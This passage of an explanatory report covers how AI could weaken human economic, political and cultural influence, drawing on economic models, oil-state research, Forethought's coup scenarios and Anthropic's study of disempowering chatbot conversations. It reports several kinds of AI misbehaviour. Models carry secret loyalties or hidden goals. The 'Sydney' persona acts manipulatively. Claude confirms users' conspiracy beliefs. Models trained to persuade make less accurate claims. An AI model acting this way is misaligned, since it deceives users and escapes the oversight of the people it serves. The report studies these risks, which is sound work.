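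| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages start at about 1.4 and end at 0.5 in both AGI scenarios, a loss of nearly two-thirds, while output ends up growing by 18% a year. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) stresses that fast enough automation can lower wages even if machines never learn to do everything.

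The scenarios differ mainly in how many hard tasks there are and how quickly machines learn to do them, and nobody knows either. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing if society deliberately reserved enough jobs for people, such as judge or priest. Slowing automation could also help workers considerably, but society would forgo a growing share of output.

Wages have fallen behind output before. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point to 1790 to 1830, when output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated. Displaced workers eventually found jobs in the new factories, but in the AGI scenarios machines could do the new jobs too.

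### Wages and the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what a person's work would be worth once AI can do any job, given enough computing capacity. An employer would then have no reason to pay a person more than it costs to replace them:

Highest wage = computing needed to replace the person × price of computing

If $12 of computing can replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work, the bookkeeper can earn at most $12 an hour. People would still have work, because computing would be scarce and employing a human bookkeeper would free some of it for other uses. Some jobs might still be done entirely by people, particularly in areas such as hospitality and live performance, which Restrepo thinks don't need to expand for the economy to grow. But those jobs would pay less than it would cost to automate them, because otherwise companies would automate them.

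Total wages therefore have a ceiling, while the amount of computing keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. At the higher estimate, eight billion brains perform about 10²⁸. If replacing each person took a brain's worth of computing and the world's computers reached 10³⁰ calculations a second, wages would make up less than 1% of all income.

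Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much. The pre-AGI economy in Restrepo's model contains no machines, which explains the apparent contradiction with Korinek and Suh. In the wage table, too, workers earn 1.0 both without automation and with full automation. They lose the extra pay they earned in between, when they worked with machines that mostly belonged to others. Workers who set up an AGI-free zone today would need factories and land to earn their present wages there.

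### Competition for land and energy

Restrepo acknowledges that the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for any other scarce resource. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, examine this problem. In their model, machine labour *M* is a perfect substitute for human labour *H*:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*)

At first, an extra unit of machine labour lowers wages and raises the income of owners of the other capital, *K*, by the same total amount. Wages may recover if investors can build more of this capital. But they can't build more land, so as machine labour multiplies, companies bid up the price of land and natural resources, and real wages fall.

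Suppose a household earns $4,000 a month and spends $1,500 on rent and energy and $2,500 on everything else. If AI halves the price of everything else but competition triples the cost of rent and energy, the same purchases cost $5,750, and the household is poorer even though most of what it buys is cheaper.

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider an extreme case in which AI systems act for themselves and use their income to make more AI systems. The human population could fall even without starvation, because people might have fewer children if they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for them.

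This squeeze may be a long way off. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of world income, and they see few signs that this share is rising. But when Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource even a modest 10% share of income in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years instead of rising forever.

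### Richer, with a smaller share

People could also lose economic influence while their wages rose. Suppose output grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 10%:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | Ten times as much |
| Labour income | 60 | 100 | Up by two-thirds |
| Labour share | 60% | 10% | Down by five-sixths |
| Owners' income | 40 | 900 | 22.5 times as much |

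With the same number of workers and stable prices, the average worker can buy two-thirds more than before. But owners now receive nine dollars for every dollar of wages, up from 67 cents. Companies would give much more weight to what owners want when deciding what to produce, including whatever owners want for their machines. Anything in fixed supply would also become harder for workers to afford. If rents rose tenfold along with output, the same share of a worker's pay would rent only a sixth as much space.

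This is relative disempowerment if workers have no other income. But the labour share measures only what people earn by working. If people own the machines, they also receive the other 900. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* describes a world in which humanity lives off the AI economy as a class of owners as possible, and perhaps close to the best outcome for people, but argues that people can't rely on ownership to bring it about.

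### Who would own the machines

Ownership is much more concentrated than wages. Trammell and Patel measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans owe at least as much as they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which add nothing to the production of computers, robots or energy.

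In the example, if 42% of people own nothing that earns an income and all wages are equal, those people receive 25% of all income before the change and 4% after it, even though their pay rises by two-thirds.

According to Trammell and Patel, the accumulation of wealth has tended to limit its own effect on inequality. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich bought more machinery, each machine earned less and the workers who operated it became more valuable. This stops once machines can operate other machines. Owners who save more or earn higher returns can then grow richer relative to the rest indefinitely. Rich investors also have better access to private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

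Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality between countries would also last longer, because poor countries have mostly caught up by making better use of their workers.

The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that technology good enough to replace workers easily also makes last year's AI obsolete. If a $1,000 processor loses 40% of its value in a year, its owner has to earn $400 to break even, so owners would keep less than their share of output suggests. Albrecht also calls an economy with no role for labour a "knife-edge" case. This is a good reason to doubt that the labour share will reach zero soon. But obsolescence doesn't give anything to people who own no capital,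 and even a labour share of 10% would leave them with little influence.

### Does an owner still steer?

Ownership gives people control only if others respect it. Korinek and Stiglitz think people could enforce their ownership of AI systems about as intelligent as humans, for example by threatening to switch them off. They think people might do no better against much more intelligent systems than a two-year-old would enforcing property rights against adults. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson also thinks it is contradictory to assume that AI becomes dominant while property law stays the same.

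A two-year-old can own a house because adults run courts that protect children's property. Weak owners can keep what they have if someone stronger enforces the law for them. The danger is that human owners would depend on AI systems both to enforce the law and to run their property.

Even with reliable courts, owners may leave nearly every decision to AI. Trammell and Patel expect the best AI advisers to make the investment decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to choose companies' suppliers and staff too, and to guide much of what consumers buy. Many people with pensions already own shares in companies whose decisions they never follow. An owner could tell an AI adviser to maximise her returns and leave the rest to it. She would keep real power as long as it obeyed her and she could check the result, because she could still tell it to sell a data centre and build a school.

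But using that power may be expensive. Suppose one owner lets an adviser invest freely and earns 10% a year, while another forbids certain investments on principle and earns 9%. If they start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, after a century the second has 40% as much as the first. Trammell and Patel argue that if capital produces nearly all income, almost everything will eventually belong to people who start rich, save the most and invest for long-term growth. Owners who want to do anything else with their wealth would then tend to hold a shrinking share of the total.

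Some owners may also give up control on purpose. Families can already set up trusts that keep descendants from spending their inheritance quickly, and Trammell and Patel expect these trusts to spread because a family that wasted its capital could never earn it back. If an AI system managed the trust, the heirs could be very rich but have no say in how it used their fortune.

Korinek says in UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible. People could own every share in such an economy. It would arise if they gave their AI systems a standing instruction to grow and never changed it.

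Ownership therefore protects people's income better than it protects their control, and it protects only those who own something. A few thousand owners who checked their advisers' work might keep real control. That would prevent AI systems from running the economy unsupervised, but everyone else would have hardly any more influence than if AI systems were running it that way.

### What US figures can show

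Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues' 60% figure for the labour share also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so the gap between the two figures does not mean the labour share has fallen by ten points.

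Other figures look less dramatic. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0%, although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. Goldman Sachs, the investment bank that made the count, also estimates that data-centre projects have raised construction employment to 319,000 jobs above its trend.

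Low unemployment is weak evidence that human work is keeping its value. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone has a job even when wages collapse, because pay falls until employers hire them. Korinek and Stiglitz expect unemployment mainly when wages can't fall far enough or when jobs disappear faster than people can find new ones. The unemployment rate may therefore depend more on how fast the change happens than on how far it has gone. AI agents' rapid progress on the Remote Labor Index hasn't raised unemployment much so far.

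The layoff count could overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or it may stop hiring without laying anyone off, as many of the companies that Anthropic interviewed did. Irwin and colleagues cite research that found worse job prospects for people starting out in occupations exposed to AI but not for experienced workers, which fits a slowdown in hiring.

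The labour share comes closest to measuring what the models predict. In the wage table, it falls from 91% to 65% while wages are still rising, so it could give an earlier warning than wages or unemployment. But it also falls when profits rise for reasons other than automation, and the AI boom has enriched chipmakers and cloud companies whether or not their customers have replaced any workers. A fall in the labour share would be stronger evidence of automation if it were largest in the industries that use AI most, and if pay there stopped rising while output continued to grow.

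### Sharing the income

The economy in the example could easily support everyone. A 30% tax on owners' income would raise 270, nearly three times what all workers earn. Restrepo suggests paying people a universal income, or treating computing capacity as a public resource and distributing the income from it. Korinek and Stiglitz think subsidised jobs might be better than cash if people find meaning in work, though they note that most people can live meaningfully after they retire.

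Collecting the tax would be harder. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment into the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after about a decade if the return is 5% a year, and after a year if the return is 100%. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, because they wouldn't need skilled local workers.

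Trammell and Patel therefore want a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They admit it would slow growth and countries would struggle to agree on it. Punishing tax havens might not work, since a country that attracted enough capital could soon outgrow all the others combined.

Albrecht objects that taxing capital hurts workers while the economy still needs them. The wage model supports this while workers are scarce, because more machinery then raises wages, so a tax that discourages investment lowers them. Once workers and machines are interchangeable, the wage equals *A* however much machinery there is, and the objection is much weaker. A government would have to judge which stage its economy had reached, and wages could fall quickly as it moved from the first to the second.

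Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing resources in fixed supply, such as land, because land can't move abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of it. If these resources earn 5% of income, taxing those earnings at 100% would raise only 50 in the example, half of what workers earn. The tax would raise more if land and energy became scarcer and earned a larger share of income, which is also when people would need the money most.

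Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would pay ten cents for each dollar of usage it billed. Cloud providers would check token counts, because AI companies could otherwise underreport them. If the providers couldn't verify the counts from outside, they would apply an average rate for that kind of model or inspect the system directly. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. How to tax people who run models on their own hardware remains unsolved.

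To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would apply a token tax only to final consumers and exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would then not pay the tax, while a customer who asked a chatbot for a recipe would pay it. So the tax could raise money but would do little to slow the replacement of workers.

None of these taxes would give people a say in what the machines do, and a basic income would leave them dependent on the state continuing to pay it. Shared ownership could do more. Korinek and Stiglitz discuss giving workers shares in companies, and Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. If everyone owned an equal part of a fund holding 20% of the capital in the example, together they would receive 180 on top of the 100 they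 earned by working.

Many people would be tempted to sell their shares, and those who did might never be able to buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might be necessary to limit how fast people may spend their capital. Korinek and Stiglitz consider forbidding people to sell their land and energy holdings to AI systems, which would create a kind of human "reservation".

Shares usually carry votes as well as income. A citizens' fund could use its votes to make companies keep human review or to stop them from buying up farmland. If its managers were told only to maximise returns and left the voting to AI systems, the citizens would be as passive as any other owner. A fund that did use its votes might earn less than its competitors, but it could accept this without losing members if nobody could sell their part of the fund.

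## Whether states and public opinion would still answer to people

A basic income or a citizens' fund is only as safe as the state that guarantees it. If people earn little from their work, they will depend more on governments, while governments may depend less on them. Public opinion might not correct this, because AI could also change what people believe and want.

### Why rulers share power

Even a dictator needs people to work, obey and fight. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights to its soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think investment in education and the rule of law under autocrats helped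 turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies two generations later.

AI could supply most of what rulers now need from people:

| Rulers need | How this gives people influence | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | A strike cuts the government's revenue | Taxes on AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse to fire on a crowd, or join it | Surveillance systems, drones and robots |
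| Officials | They can question, delay or leak an order | AI systems that draft laws and apply them |

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending, and protesters demand a reform that would cost 15% of its revenue. A general strike could cut revenue by up to 80% for as long as it lasts, so giving in is cheaper. If AI companies provide 90% of revenue instead, the strike could cut it by only 10%, and the government can wait for the strike to end.

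Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if the state could control them, would not take bribes or build up power of their own. But they also would not refuse an order on grounds of conscience, which may appeal to rulers who want obedience.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the same reasoning to anyone with power. Governments educate people, and companies train and pay them, partly because they get useful work in return. Once AI does the work, they lose that reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine expect companies to freeze junior hiring first and then lay off people at higher and higher levels. They named the "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

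### What oil states show

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil and taxes its citizens little. Because pumping oil takes few workers, these states are the closest existing example of a government that can do without most of its people.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared the democracy scores of 113 states between 1971 and 1997, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ross allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the state's score five years earlier and the year. Oil exports worth about 45% of GDP, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory well, because farming employs many more people and pays most of its income to them rather than to the state.

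Ross considers three explanations, all of which could apply to AI:

- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so citizens demand less of a say.
- They can spend more on internal security.
- Growth based on oil doesn't bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy.

Some specialists doubt the link between taxes and democracy. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

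The other main objection is that oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. A country with a long history of royal rule might have stayed a monarchy even without oil. One way to address this is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross acknowledges in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant in a test of this kind.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made such comparisons with data going back as far as 1800 and found no resource curse. Of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined individually, most became more democratic over time.

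Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the late 1970s. But after 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate under a stricter definition of an oil producer. Oil states had also become more democratic, but much less so.

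Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments took control of the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms. The explanation is plausible, but many new democracies also emerged after 1980 in Latin America and eastern Europe, which have few of the big oil exporters. Part of the difference may therefore reflect where the oil is. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several time-series methods in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights.

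If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effects of AI will depend partly on who receives the income from it. A state that owned the AI systems, or taxed them heavily, would resemble an oil exporter after nationalisation. If AI companies kept most of the income, the state would have less money of its own, but it might answer to the companies instead of its citizens.

### Norway and the limits of the comparison

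Norway exports a lot of oil and is still a democracy. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth* attributes this to timing, because Norway was a full democracy long before it found oil. Its politicians also keep their distance from the fund that holds the money. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that leaders who face few limits on their power before a windfall have little reason to create them afterwards.

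Ross's estimates also suggest that oil does less harm in richer countries. They predict what happens over five years when a country of 20 million people with no oil starts exporting $10 billion worth a year:

| Income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

The effect in the last row is smaller partly because $10 billion is a smaller share of a richer economy. That row seems reassuring for the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are, but it would be a poor guide if AI produced most of a rich country's income.

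Norway has the same weakness as evidence. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth about 13% of GDP, compared with 46% in Kuwait, so the government still relied on people for most of what the economy produced. Norway's democracy survived a large windfall, but that doesn't show that a democracy can survive when the state hardly needs its citizens' work. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects to its comparison of Norway with the Congo on other grounds, arguing that the two countries differ in too many ways for institutions alone to explain the outcome.

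The comparison with oil states understates the problem in one respect, because their rulers can do without most taxpayers but still need soldiers, police and clerks, who can desert or rebel. It may also overstate the problem, because most of the evidence concerns autocracies that failed to become democratic, and much less concerns established democracies that collapsed. So a state that needs its people less will probably face less pressure to give them new rights, but whether it takes away existing rights depends on its institutions and on who can defend them.

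### When a few people control the AI systems

So far the state has been drifting away from its citizens without anyone planning it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a small group, or even one person, could also use AI to seize power deliberately. The people most likely to do so are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

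Coups are hard today because they need many accomplices. Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them alone.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties. A chief executive might order obedient AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, until the military bought a system that carried it.
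- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

All three require AI systems far more capable than those Forethought had seen in April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to use them widely. But none requires an AI system that seeks power. Better alignment could make the problem worse by making the systems reliably obey the wrong person. If the systems had hidden goals of their own, they might push the leaders aside after a successful coup.

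The preparations for a coup with military robots could be gradual and non-violent, even though the coup itself would be neither. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, follow presidential directives and make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow the plan to go ahead. The president has deployed no troops but no longer needs the officials who might have refused an unlawful order.

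Such a country would still have a human ruler, so its people would have lost power to a person rather than to AI. The difference might be small for almost everyone, but it matters more for prevention, because tests for AI systems that seek power would not detect a system that faithfully serves a president.

AI soldiers could also be more law-abiding than human ones. If developers trained them to refuse unlawful orders, a plotter couldn't bribe or frighten them into obeying. The risk is that copies of one model tend to make the same choices. If an unlawful order needs 100 officers and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6%, but it rises to 95% if the officers are AI copies that all make the same choice.

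### Could votes and courts hold?

A vote doesn't depend on what the voter earns. If government AI systems obeyed the law and elected ministers, elections might matter more than they do now, because a new government could carry out its programme without obstruction from officials.

Somebody has to enforce an election result. A president who loses leaves office partly because guards, generals and civil servants would stop obeying one who stayed. If AI systems do those jobs, the outcome depends on what they have learned to do when a president and a court disagree, and the previous government may have decided what they learned. Court rulings against the state also have little effect unless officials carry them out.

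Elections and courts could also remain in place while losing much of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Laws might become so complex that citizens would need an AI system to understand them, and anyone reviewing a government decision might need one too. Police could use AI to predict protests and stop them before they grew. Crime might fall and public services improve at the same time, so many voters would see little reason to object.

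Powerful people also have reasons to protect the rules. A senator or general who helps a leader escape all limits may be the next person the leader replaces with an AI system. Forethought thinks this shared interest could let powerful people keep each other in check, provided they agree on protections before any of them sees a clear chance to seize power. Wiens's model supports acting early for a similar reason.

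Forethought recommends several such protections:

- Government AI systems should follow the law and not serve a party's interests.
- Armies should buy AI systems from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty or one faulty model can't affect them all.
- No single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.
- Independent experts should examine models, their training data and the code used to train them for secret loyalties.
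- AI companies should share their most capable systems with several independent groups.

A determined leader could repeal some of these rules. Forethought thinks others would be harder to remove, such as contract terms that the software itself enforces.

Governments could also reserve certain posts for people. This would make most sense where decisions are rare and mistakes do great harm. A human court adds little delay when it rules on one disputed national election every few years, but a tax office that had people decide ten million claims would be slow and expensive. The obvious posts to reserve are those of judges who can rule against the government, officers who can order force against citizens, and officials who certify elections.

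A person in such a post also needs time to examine a case, advice from someone other than the system under review, and the power to refuse without losing the job. Otherwise the post could become a formality, like that of the insurance reviewer who approves everything.

Military competition would put pressure on rules requiring human approval for the use of force, because a country whose forces waited for approval might lose to one whose forces didn't. The pressure is weaker at home, since a foreign rival gains little if a general has to wait an hour before sending troops into the capital. A country could let AI systems respond quickly to incoming missiles and still require several people to approve any use of force against its own citizens. This would work only if the systems used against foreign forces could not be used against citizens without that approval.

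### Why culture needed living hosts

All these protections depend on people wanting to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could affect that desire too, by changing how culture develops.

Some researchers treat ideas, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread, somewhat as genes do. Some variants spread because they help people, like a good recipe or a fair way to settle disputes, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. But every variant has needed living people to remember it and pass it on, which has limited how much harm it could do. A creed that forbade its followers to eat would die with them, and a less extreme one might weaken its community until a rival creed replaced it.

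This limit is loose, since ideologies have led people to commit genocide without destroying the societies that held them. Kulveit and colleagues call it imperfect and claim only that it has ruled out the very worst possibilities.

AI could loosen the limit further because AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves. An idea might then spread because it is easy for machines to reproduce, even if it harms the people who encounter it. The nearest existing example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and some of that text ended up in later models' training data. After a few lines of prompting, models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, could then write as a similar character.

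Sydney did little damage, and people did much of the spreading because they found it entertaining. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one company's model to another's through public text, but not that such a pattern could thrive without human interest.

The speed of change might matter more. Societies take years to learn to handle a new danger, as they did with email scams and addictive social media. AI systems can produce and test many versions of a message before people become wary of one. Even if every message had to appeal to people, this could favour conspiracy theories or political stories that spread very easily and harm those who believe them.

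AI companions could have a subtler effect on public opinion. They can offer patience and affection at any hour, which most people can't get from their friends. People have usually tested their opinions on others who had their own interests and could get annoyed. Someone who talks mainly to an AI companion gets less pushback from other people, and what the companion says depends on how a company trained it.

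In relative disempowerment, human culture might flourish but still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which use modern tools to make and share more elaborate art than before but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-driven culture would manipulate people so effectively that it overrode their judgement.

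### Would people notice?

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is more dangerous than economic or political disempowerment because it is harder to notice. People notice when they can't find work, but if AI changes what they want, they may experience the result as a free choice and see nothing to resist.

One weakness of the argument is that it can fit any evidence. If people complain about AI-made culture, that counts as a sign of harm, and if they enjoy it, that may show how deep the harm goes. Values also changed enormously before AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom would have seemed wrong or baffling to many earlier societies. Calling a change a loss requires some standard other than people's present opinions.

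Sahoo's answer is to measure who is shaping culture, without asking whether people like the result. The proposed index combines four scores:

Index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

The first three scores reflect how much of the most popular material is made by people, how many decisions about what to show people are made by humans, and how much people interact with one another compared with how much they interact with AI systems. The last reflects how varied AI-made culture is. Assemblies of randomly chosen citizens would help set the weights, which add up to 1. A sharp fall in any score would trigger a review.

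Such an index could detect a fast change, but it wouldn't show whether the change was bad. A village that used AI to make films in its own endangered language would score worse on production while gaining influence over its own culture. Sahoo presents no data, so the index remains a proposal.

### What 1.5 million conversations showed

Researchers have begun to measure the effect on individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

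Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentic, or their actions don't match their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an AI system might falsely tell them that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure them into valuing jobs above wildlife, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

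A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these effects. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
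| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that spies or relatives were conspiring against them, or wrote messages to romantic partners that users seemed to send word for word. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs.

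Users mostly invited this behaviour by asking what to do or whether they were right, and they seldom disagreed with the answer. They also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment higher than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of regretting what they had done, but not when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it. A company that trained its models only on immediate approval might therefore encourage such behaviour. A model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged it in tests.

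These rates are rough because the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level can separate moderate from severe. Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported severe cases of distorted beliefs. The researchers could also have undercounted, because they saw single conversations and couldn't tell what people did afterwards. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

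### From one user to public opinion

Even exact rates of disempowerment, as Sharma and colleagues define it, would not measure humanity's loss of influence. Under their definition, a well-informed prisoner who acts on her own values is empowered, and so is a citizen who understands politics perfectly but whose vote no longer matters. Conversely, thousands of people could believe in imaginary conspiracies while voters as a whole remained firmly in charge.

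Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI systems replace people, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If those who use AI work faster but increasingly produce what the AI system favours, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values while people still put their names to it. The researchers cite an experiment in which writing assistants with a built-in opinion shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts, and an analysis suggesting that some members of the British House of Commons use AI to help write speeches.

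The direction of AI systems' influence on voters matters as much as its strength. A small nudge could decide an election if it pushes everyone the same way, whereas errors in many different directions would largely cancel out. Moving little more than one voter in a hundred from the winning side to the losing side would reverse a 51–49 result.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far AI systems can move political opinions. In three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the average conversation moved people about 9 points towards the model's position compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them about 16 points.

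Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when instructed on how to argue. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. Giving people a lot of information was the most effective approach, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

These are large effects for a single conversation, but the participants had agreed to talk to the model and gave it their attention. Many voters would ignore a political chatbot, and those who listened to one might also hear from the opposing side. If the campaigns cancelled each other out, public opinion would stay roughly where it was, though voters might be less well informed.

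The results are more worrying for an assistant that people already use every day, since nobody has to persuade them to start a conversation. A government or company that controlled a dominant assistant could slant its answers on one issue, such as whether judges should be human. That would give a few people more influence, much as in Forethought's scenarios. A slant could also arise unintentionally, if training favoured answers that make people comfortable delegating more to AI.

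Researchers could test for the second possibility by giving randomly chosen groups different assistants for several months and comparing their views on how much AI should decide. If the groups' views shifted in different directions, using assistants from several companies would offer some protection. If all the groups became more willing to hand decisions to AI, competition between the companies would not help.

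## Whether the loss would feed on itself or be resisted

People who lose influence in one part of society can often use another part to win it back. Workers whose wages are falling can vote for a government that taxes AI companies, and citizens who distrust a government can support newspapers that investigate it. These checks may correct a loss of influence in the economy, the state or culture, but the same connections can also spread the loss from one to another.

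### How one loss causes another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and culture favour whoever has influence, whether or not that helps people in general. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that has replaced its claims staff with AI could spend part of the savings on lobbying against a rule that requires human review, while the former staff would have less money to campaign for it.

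The checks may also weaken at the same time without anyone planning it, because each part of society has its own reasons to rely on AI. Companies want higher profits, governments want to keep up with other countries, and people who enjoy AI companions want others to accept them.

Culture also has a feedback loop, because language models learn from what people write, and people increasingly write and think with the help of language models. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that even if developers filter machine-written text out of their training data, the remaining human text isn't independent of AI. A person who has talked to a chatbot every day for years may write an essay alone and still repeat its opinions.

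### When a rescue creates dependence

Attempts to fix one part of society can leave people more exposed in another. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, and their main example is a state that supports people who have lost their wages.

Suppose a household earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,000 of it in tax. If enough households stop working or paying tax, the government runs short of money. Then suppose AI takes over the household's work, and the government taxes AI companies and pays the household $3,000 a month. The household can spend as much as before, but it can no longer put pressure on the government by withholding tax, and the government can now cut off its income. The government could, for instance, suspend payments to people who join an illegal protest and then make more kinds of protest illegal.

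The payment is still much better than poverty. The danger depends partly on how easily officials can stop the payment. A payment that every adult receives automatically, and that only a court can suspend, gives a government less leverage than one that officials renew each month.

Other remedies also reduce one risk while increasing another. A government could protect people from manipulative AI-made culture by regulating it, but would then have more control over what citizens read and watch. Voters could guard against that control by making more decisions directly, but any influence AI had on public opinion would then have more effect on those decisions.

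### How large the total loss could be

A simple formula shows when such losses stay limited. Suppose that each point of economic influence people lose costs them *k* points of political influence, and that each point of political influence they lose costs them *m* points of economic influence. An initial economic loss of 1 point then leads to a further economic loss of *km* points, which leads to another of (*km*)², and so on. If *km* is below 1, the total is

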